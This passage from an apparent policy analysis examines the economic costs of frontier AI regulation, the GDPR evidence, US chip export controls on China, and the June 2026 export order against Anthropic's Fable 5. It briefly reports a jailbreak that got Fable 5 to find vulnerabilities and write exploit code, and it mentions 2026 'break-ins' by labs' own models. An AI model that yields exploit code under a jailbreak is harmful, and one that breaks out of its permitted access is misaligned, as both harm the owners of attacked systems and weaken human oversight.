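| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

With the threshold, no developer pays more than 2% of its revenue, but the burden jumps when a company crosses the line. In Illinois, the first audit is due in 2028, and for a company that qualifies later, the duty starts 90 days after it qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit would need another $50 million in sales to make up for a $10 million bill, so it might prefer staying at $490 million to growing to $520 million. It would still want to reach $1 billion, and frontier developers have been growing so fast that few would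 spend long near the line. A legislature could smooth the jump by phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $1 billion. For an exempt company already at the frontier, the $10 million it saves matters much less than the tests it can skip.

The EU uses computing power instead of revenue to decide which models face its safety duties. Computing power is a rough guide to a developer's wealth, since by the Future Society's figures, a developer needed to invest about €234 million to train a model at the EU's threshold. As chips and training methods improve, poorer developers will be able to reach the threshold. Unless the EU raises it, the fixed cost of compliance will burden them more than it burdens richer developers.

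If all competitors face the same cost, they can pass it on to customers. The developer earning $10 billion could cover it by raising prices 0.1%. A developer whose rivals escape the cost has to absorb most of it in lower profits. If the cost drives small developers out, the remaining developers face less competition, but this does little for safety. In the earlier example of developers splitting one budget, going from five competitors to four raises each one's safety spending only from 0.56 to 0.57.

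### When waiting costs more than paperwork

The typical leading model holds the top place for about 49 days. If the lead is worth an extra $10 million a day to its developer, roughly 6% of Anthropic's daily revenue by the summer of 2026, a 30-day review that only this developer faces would use up 61% of its time in front and cost it $300 million. The paperwork in the previous example cost $10 million for a whole year. Some leading models hold the top place for less than 30 days, and the review would remove their lead altogether.

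A review changes the order of release only if the leading developer's delay exceeds its rival's by more than the original lead. If developer A finishes a model 20 days before developer B and both then face a 30-day review, A still releases 20 days before B. If only A faces the review, B releases ten days before A.

A delay common to all rivals therefore costs none of them its rank, provided that three things hold:

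- **The review takes the same time for everyone.** If A's takes 55 days because its model is more complicated and B's takes 30, B releases first even though the law treats them alike.
- **The reviewer has enough staff.** If models have to queue, a developer might submit an unfinished one early to reserve its place.
- **Every serious rival is covered.** A rival outside the law gains the full 30 days, though it needs to be less than 30 days behind to overtake.

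When every developer must delay release by a month, each still loses some revenue because its new models start earning later. But it loses much less than a developer that waits alone, because customers have nothing better to switch to in the meantime. Customers bear the rest of the cost by using older models for that month. A developer can also shorten the delay by running the review while it prepares the launch. If preparation would have taken 20 days anyway, a 30-day review adds only ten days.

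Delays from pre-release reviews don't add up from one model to the next, because the developer can train a successor during the review. The wait that Amodei suggested before using a new model to develop the next one would push back every later model. Estimates of the compliance burden based on hours of paperwork would miss this difference.

### What Europe's privacy law did to technology firms

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, offers the best evidence on how a large digital regulation affects firms. It took effect in May 2018 and applied to European companies but left many American ones uncovered, so economists can compare the two groups.

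Investment in young companies appears to have fallen soon after the GDPR took effect. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared changes in venture deals in the EU with those in the United States. Relative to American ventures, EU ventures closed 17.6% fewer deals a week and raised 39.6% less in an average deal. The study covers only the first few months of the law, when investors knew least about how regulators would enforce it. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison overstates the total loss.

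*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, while the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of developers' entry and users' choices, the paper estimated that the long-run benefit to app users, leaving aside any gain in privacy, fell by about a third. Many of the lost apps had few users, but developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of attempts also prevents some hits. Because the app store is worldwide, the study had no store unaffected by the GDPR for comparison, and other changes at the time could explain part of the drop.

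Firms that stayed in business used less data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. EU firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% compared with similar American firms. The pattern fits a 20% rise in the cost of data. Computing fell along with data because firms need the two together.

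In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tested whether the GDPR benefited large companies. They tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, the websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

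These results support the concern about fixed costs and suggest that uncertain customers choose a supplier they already know. A bank unsure whether a small developer's model complies with the AI Act might choose OpenAI for the same reason that a website kept Google. The studies also show that data from the first weeks after a law takes effect may exaggerate its lasting effect on the market.

Frontier safety rules probably won't cause losses as large as the GDPR's. The GDPR applied to millions of firms, including app developers who could give up a product at almost no cost. California's heaviest duties apply to only a handful of companies, which have spent billions and won't leave the market to avoid paying for an audit. The GDPR also made personal data, which firms use every day, more expensive. Copyright and privacy rules similarly raise the price of the text and images that developers train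 on, so these rules are likely to slow frontier AI more than a duty to publish a safety framework would. GovAI's finding that data protection law caused most of the known launch delays in Europe is consistent with this.

### Does regulation hand ground to rivals?

ITIF and the Cato Institute both argue that the indirect damage from regulation is much larger than the cost of compliance. ITIF receives funding from technology companies, and Cato is libertarian and opposes most economic regulation. Both choose examples that favour their case, though their arguments may still be right.

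ITIF reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, the equivalent of 355 engineers working for a year. That was about half of one percent of Meta's workforce, which was around 70,000 at the time. The loss of engineering time was real but hardly enough to decide who builds the best model, and it is unlikely that all of that time would otherwise have gone to AI.

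ITIF also notes that American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines, although they account for only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. Imports are a poor measure of their business in Europe, because the largest American companies serve Europeans through subsidiaries in Ireland. Fines also don't measure the cost of compliance, since a company can avoid them by obeying the law. Chinese companies pay fines too. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of Europeans' data to China.

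Regulation helps China in the way ITIF fears only if it noticeably slows American developers while Chinese ones escape it. Both have to meet the AI Act's duties in Europe, though these are difficult to enforce against open-weight models. Neither has to meet them elsewhere, but an American company might apply European rules worldwide. ITIF cites a RAND study in which the global market share of Chinese language models rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. The largest gains were in developing countries, where EU rules don't apply, so R1's low price and capability explain the rise better than European regulation does.

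In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, which the Cato Institute published in June 2025, Joshua Levine argues that a rule's real cost includes every invention it prevents, and that this cost grows when a law covers a technology with many uses. He also warns that complex rules favour companies with large legal departments. The evidence on the GDPR partly supports him, since fewer apps appeared, young ventures raised less money, and Google and Facebook gained, at least for a while.

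Levine's broader comparison of America and Europe is weaker. He points out that the seven largest American technology firms are together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and he calls Europe's approach to regulation a key reason. But most of the American firms were far ahead before the GDPR took effect. They also had a single large home market and more investors willing to back risky companies. He says that the AI Act was already discouraging developers from launching in Europe, whereas GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any launch.

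Levine's warning about start-ups also applies less to the state laws that later passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York aimed its law at small developers. His reasoning is a stronger argument against long pre-release reviews, or against rules for every business that uses AI. A full account of a rule's costs would also have to subtract the harm the rule prevents, which is as hard to observe as the inventions that never appeared because of it.

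The most optimistic reply is the Porter hypothesis. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that a well-designed rule can push firms to find improvements they had overlooked, sometimes enough to offset the cost of complying. When the electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, it found a method that cost less and improved its products. Critics replied that firms looking for profit should find most such savings without a law.

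Economists now separate a weak version of the Porter hypothesis, in which regulation leads to some innovation, from a strong one, in which regulated firms end up more competitive. Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2011) tested both in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, using a survey of about 4,000 factories in seven rich countries. Stricter environmental policy was associated with more environmental research, which in turn improved business performance, but not by enough to offset the direct cost of the rules. The results therefore did not support the strong version. Privacy law has had similarly mixed effects. Martin, Matt and colleagues (2019) found in *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation* that the GDPR led some start-ups to develop new products and others to abandon theirs.

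For AI, the weak version is quite plausible. A requirement for outside audits creates customers for companies that build better safety tests, and developers might then test faster. A faster test would also ease competitive pressure, because a developer would gain less time by skipping it. But a new testing method can take years to develop, while a developer with a rival close behind has to decide within weeks what to do.

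## Export controls on chips: who pays and whether the race slows

Controls on chip exports mostly cost chip sellers and the foreign developers and data centres that can no longer buy or rent chips freely, whereas a safety rule costs the developers that have to follow it. By slowing foreign developers, export controls could absorb competitive pressure on domestic developers without placing any duty on them. The United States adopted its controls to protect its military and technological lead, so any gain in safety would be a side effect.

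### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad controls in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, a weaker chip it could still sell in China, and DeepSeek later used it to build its V3 and R1 models. BIS tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

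| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the limits to chips like the H800 |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule" extends chip licensing to most of the world and adds a control on some closed models |
| April 2025 | Nvidia now needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to fit the 2023 limits |
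| May 2025 | The Trump administration shelves the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales to China of the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill |

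The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not enforce its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and formally rescinded it in a November 2026 rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In the meantime, exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as BIS guidance (2026) confirmed. But those companies could legally rent the same chips from someone else's data centre.

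Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), companies selling H200 chips to China must show that American customers will still have enough supply. The Federal Register text also caps a seller's shipments to China at half of what it ships to American users. An outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff on chips imported for foreign customers. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so the tariff works as a charge on selling them to China.

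By May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have increased China's AI computing power by roughly a fifth. But Nvidia says it made only "limited shipments", and in November it said they had stopped. Beijing had in effect blocked the imports to help Chinese chipmakers, though Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that Beijing made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

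The change still affected which chips China could buy. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that it cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Three bills in Congress would reverse some of this. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and would have Washington impose controls itself if negotiations fell short. The bills had cleared their last committee chairman by 4 December but were not yet law.

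### What American suppliers lose

The best evidence on suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of what happened to American companies when BIS added their Chinese customers to its lists of restricted buyers. It compares these suppliers with similar-sized companies in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customers on the lists.

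Over the 20 days after a listing, the average affected supplier's shares returned 2.5% less than standard market models predicted. This was a loss of $857 million in market value per supplier, or about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers in the sample. In the following years, their revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% relative to the comparison group, and banks lent to them on worse terms.

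The suppliers also lost business that the law still allowed. They ended at least 50% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared that these customers would resell to the listed ones. For at least three years, they failed to replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

These losses may not carry over to AI chips. The share-price and company data end in 2022, before demand for them boomed, and the study covers lists of named buyers, not limits on a whole class of chip. A supplier that lost Huawei in 2019 had to look for another customer, but American developers already compete for Nvidia's best chips. The requirement that H200 exports not leave American customers short makes sense only if those customers want more chips than they can get.

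Few customers outside China want the chips that Nvidia designs for that market. When BIS began to require licences for one of them, the H20, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for stock it could no longer count on selling. It now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although Eastland reports that it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, has more at stake in the new bills because it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

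Companies that bear the cost of an export control have reason to fight it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful campaign to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Nvidia's position weakened in late 2026 because of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that American officials were investigating for export violations.

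Frontier developers in the United States pay almost none of the cost of chip export controls. They may even gain, because chips that can't be sold to China are available to them. The controls therefore don't push them to cut spending on safety, as a large compliance bill might.

### What Chinese developers pay

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates that China has AI computing power equal to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. IFP attributes about 24% of that to chips rented abroad and 22% to smuggling, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

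Both routes are awkward and expensive. In 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding hundreds of gigabytes of training data to use American chips there, according to China Digital Times' *As Export Controls Fuel Domestic Innovation, China’s AI Industry Closes Gap* (2025). Chinese developers also have less money for such workarounds. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

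The November rule on rented chips has added delays. The president of Tencent told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. A source in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* says that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

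Chinese chips can fill only part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. IFP's figures, which David Feith cites in an essay for the Hudson Institute, put Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of America's. Memory is a serious bottleneck. The Chinese company CXMT has started making a type of memory that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the chips work, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

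Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In 2025 its engineers and the start-up SiliconFlow reported that a system of 384 Huawei chips ran DeepSeek's R1 faster than a leading Nvidia-based system. They were testing their own product, and running a finished model is easier than training a new one.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that scarce computing power and capital, along with Beijing's priorities, had pushed Chinese companies towards efficient models and practical uses of AI. The Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026) notes that Chinese developers relaxed some accuracy requirements to make their models faster and cheaper.

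The controls could also make Chinese developers less careful. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't profitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. If one of them lost a quarter of its computing power, it would still need to release a model, and it might cut safety tests because they use the same scarce chips as training. The controls would then reduce competitive pressure on American developers while increasing it in China. How much this matters depends on whether a developer that is behind can still cause a disaster.

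### The bill for third countries

Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, largely to serve Chinese customers. The November rule applies to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies the computing power of more than about 750 H100 chips. Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers.

Some companies have already lost money. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai-based operator, abandoned a $49 million land deal and lost its deposit. Others may have to cut their prices to attract new customers. Aolani, a Singaporean company that rents chips to ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. American developers could therefore get a discount on renting the chips that their Chinese rivals have to give up.

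The rule also requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian company building a data centre for Malaysian hospitals would therefore need a licence, while an American competitor building in Malaysia would not if it met those requirements.

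BIS has grounds for suspicion. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. Individual cases are much harder to document. C4ADS, a non-profit funded mostly by the US government, traced only $13.4 million of chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025.

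Stricter rules on renting chips could increase smuggling. Some industry officials expect that small operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished.

### Where the chips are and who uses them

A licence approves a particular buyer and purpose, but both can change after the sale. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it knew, or ignored warning signs, that the chips would go somewhere illegal. BIS therefore has to find out where a chip is. For rented chips, it also has to know who is using them, since a chip can stay in Malaysia while a company in Beijing trains a model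 on it. Sometimes it has to know what the chips are doing, because the November rule exempts systems that recommend videos or products, and companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba both run those systems and train advanced models.

Inspections can fail even when they take place. In December 2025 an American officer visited a warehouse in South-East Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company had already sent the servers to China and showed the officer dummies with stickers from the real machines. BIS had only eight such officers abroad in 2025, though it expects to have 20 by the end of 2026.

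Avellar and Grunewald think a chip's response time could help verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen would need more than 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so they can't make the chip appear closer than it is. This check would detect stolen chips only once someone connected them, and it wouldn't identify the user.

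Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In late 2026, with the Chip Security Act close to passing, Nvidia began requiring some foreign customers to install software that can report where its chips are.

### Open-source activity after American policy changes

The controls may have changed how Chinese developers work as well as how much they can do. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They counted forks (copies of a project that programmers make to use or change it) around four American policy events between 2022 and 2024.

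After these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project (about one extra fork every seven weeks) among users Jin and colleagues associate with China, but by only 0.012 (about one every 83 weeks) among those they associate with the United States. Jin and colleagues also found that, after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them efficiently.

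Jin and colleagues say the events are "associated" with these changes and don't claim that they caused them. Their caution is justified, because other things happened at the same time. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the last of the four events, the export rules of 2 December 2024, and Chinese programmers would have rushed to copy it anyway. The comparison also starts from the week before each event. For the October 2022 rules, that week was China's National Day holiday, so forks would probably have risen afterwards even without a new rule. Comparing against projects unrelated to language models should remove most of the holiday effect, but the 0.143 figure doesn't include that comparison.

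One of the four events, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, mainly subsidised chip factories in the United States and was not an export control.

The study also infers a user's country from the time of day, counting every fork (a copy of a project) made before 18:00 as Chinese and every later one as American. If the times are in universal time, as GitHub's normally are, a programmer in Berlin who forks a project after lunch counts as Chinese. The Chinese window covers 18 of the day's 24 hours, so a worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would look three times as large in China as in the United States. The measured rise is 12 times as large in China, so the unequal windows probably don't explain all of the difference, though the remainder need not be due to American policy.

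### Do controls buy time or spur a rival?

Supporters of chip controls expect them to widen the American lead and so give American developers time for safety work. Critics expect China to develop its own replacements for what it can't buy. They think this will eventually make the American lead smaller than it would have been without the controls, and that the controls will further reduce trust between the two countries.

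The case for a wider lead starts from the gap in computing power. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China but leads in capability by only 6.5 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's calculation that this advantage should produce a 13-month lead, and attributes the difference to Chinese developers distilling American models.

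ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* claims that the November rule alone could add half a year to the US lead. That figure measures the lead in computing power, and the gain in capability may be smaller. If 16 times the computing power, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead in capability, each doubling adds about 3.25 months. Losing all its rented chips would reduce China's computing power by 24%, which is 0.4 of a doubling, or 1.3 months. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to about three months. This rough estimate ignores the disruption of moving to new chips, which could make the delay longer at first. It also assumes that a lost rented chip matters no more than any other, whereas ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models.

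The strongest evidence for the critics comes from an older control, the 2007 US restrictions on exports to China of goods with both military and civilian uses. Officials had drawn up a list of 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

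The restricted firms raised their research spending by 49.1% and applied for 41.3% more patents. Chinese suppliers of the same products filed more than four times as many related patents as before. Unlike the GitHub study, this one compares restricted firms with firms that policymakers nearly restricted, so it is much better evidence of cause. But officials decided not to restrict some products partly because they mattered less to the military, so the two groups of firms may have differed. More patents also don't show that China could match the restricted goods. Chinese firms' total imports of those goods, from all countries, fell by more than half.

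Crosignani and colleagues similarly found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, with no significant change in their total number of suppliers. The controls also gave Chinese toolmakers customers. Chinese chip factories had avoided domestic tools because foreign ones were better, but American Affairs argues that the 2022 rules added "rocket fuel" to the toolmakers' efforts by making the supply of foreign tools unreliable. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips, called the controls "a failure".

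CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* adds that lost sales deprive American firms of money they need to stay ahead. Crosignani and colleagues' results only partly support this. Affected suppliers lost cash and staff, but their capital spending didn't fall significantly.

China has so far been slow to replace restricted AI chips with its own. Four years after the first controls, Huawei produces a small fraction of what Nvidia does. The controls on chipmaking machines are probably part of the reason, since a Chinese firm that can't buy chips also can't easily buy the tools to make them. Some of the goods under controls in 2007 were much easier to copy.

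Both sides could be right at different times, with the lead growing in 2027 and shrinking in the 2030s. If so, the controls would be most useful for safety in the next few years. They would also use up American leverage. China might accept limits on its AI in exchange for American chips while it still needs them, but it would have less reason to bargain if it made its own.

The November rule offers a chance to test the two accounts:

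| Evidence | If controls buy time | If controls spur a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap on the same tests | Widens and stays wide | Widens at first, then closes faster than it did before |
| Chinese chip output | Stays near forecasts from before the controls | Overtakes them, especially for the restricted products |
| Developers that relied on rented chips | Fall behind Chinese rivals that didn't and stay behind | Switch to domestic chips and recover |

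The last comparison is the most useful because the rule affects some Chinese developers more than others. Lin quotes an analyst who says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres. Comparing them with developers that already trained on Huawei's chips would control for influences on all Chinese developers, such as a general shortage of memory. But American companies began to block distillation more aggressively in the autumn of 2026, and Moonshot was one of the developers they accused, so either the rule or the blocking could explain a delay at Moonshot.

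### Has any leader spent its lead on safety?

A wider lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of the extra time for safety. The American lead over China has averaged about seven months since 2023, yet there is no clear case of an American developer using it to test for longer. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted weeks and followed break-ins by their own models. The November rule can't have prompted them, because it came later.

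Officials have treated the lead over China as a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". If every month counts with a six-month lead, the same may be true with a 12-month one, particularly since nobody in Washington could tell Qian how large a lead would be enough.

Competition among American developers is the other obstacle. Suppose OpenAI leads Anthropic by seven weeks and the best Chinese developer by 26. OpenAI can delay a release by at most seven weeks before it loses first place. If a chip control doubles its lead over the Chinese developer to 52 weeks, the limit is still seven. In some formal models a larger advantage makes the leader more careful, but the advantage that matters is the one over its nearest rival, and a control on exports to China doesn't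 slow an American rival. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if no competitor will soon have one, but a chip control alone can't meet that condition for the same reason.

A law that binds all American developers could let them use their lead over China for safety work. A seven-month lead allows only two of the 90-day waits that Amodei suggested, but a 13-month lead would allow four. None of the three chip bills in the defence package would require American developers to wait.

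## Export controls on AI models: the June 2026 order

Chip export controls limit the hardware that foreign developers can use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied the same body of law to two finished models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the first company burdened was Anthropic, an American frontier developer.

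### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying system, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

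Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Accounts of what followed differ. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic says officials gave it only a verbal description of a narrow jailbreak.

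At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique over 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these go to an older model instead. Government researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a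 review of the remaining risks, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials.

### A letter to one company

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule normally needs. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

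Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person.

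Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the country counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opened Mythos 5 at Anthropic's office in San Francisco, the department could treat that as an export to India. This is why the order covered Anthropic's own staff.

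A ban of this kind locks out fewer engineers at American labs than Graylin and Rosenwasser say. They say it locks out most of them, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad, but that figure includes people who have become citizens or permanent residents and so are not foreign persons.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, but a customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's parameters. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's export bureau advised that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

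The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rules expressly exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible but unsettled. It is strongest over the model's parameters, which some Anthropic employees handle. It might also extend to individual answers, if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. But that would justify a ban on all use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute.

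Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department withdrew the order a week later. Withdrawing it did not settle what the law allows, so another developer could receive a similar letter.

### What the government asked of OpenAI

The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not issue an export order for it, though Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration extended the restrictions to the model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that they made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

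OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners that the government had individually approved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". It released the model to the public on 9 July, after CAISI tested it. A White House official denied having cleared the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

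| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Licence requirement under export law | Request from the White House |
| When it came | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Customers with access in the meantime | None | About 20 approved partners |
| Time without public access | 19 days | 13 days |

The official is right about the law, but HSF Kramer warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to refuse a voluntary review. OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose a product in one evening. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. The threat may not have been decisive, though, because OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic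 order.

### Who bore the cost

Anthropic lost 19 days of Fable 5 sales but could still sell its other models, which limited the damage. Its foreign staff could not use Mythos 5 until 26 June. Rozenshtein had warned that such a control might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

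American customers also lost access, although they were not the target. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that called either model, including tools that switch automatically to the newest version. Companies then had to check whether a replacement complied with their contracts and industry rules. A bank might need to repeat validation for the replacement before using it with customers.

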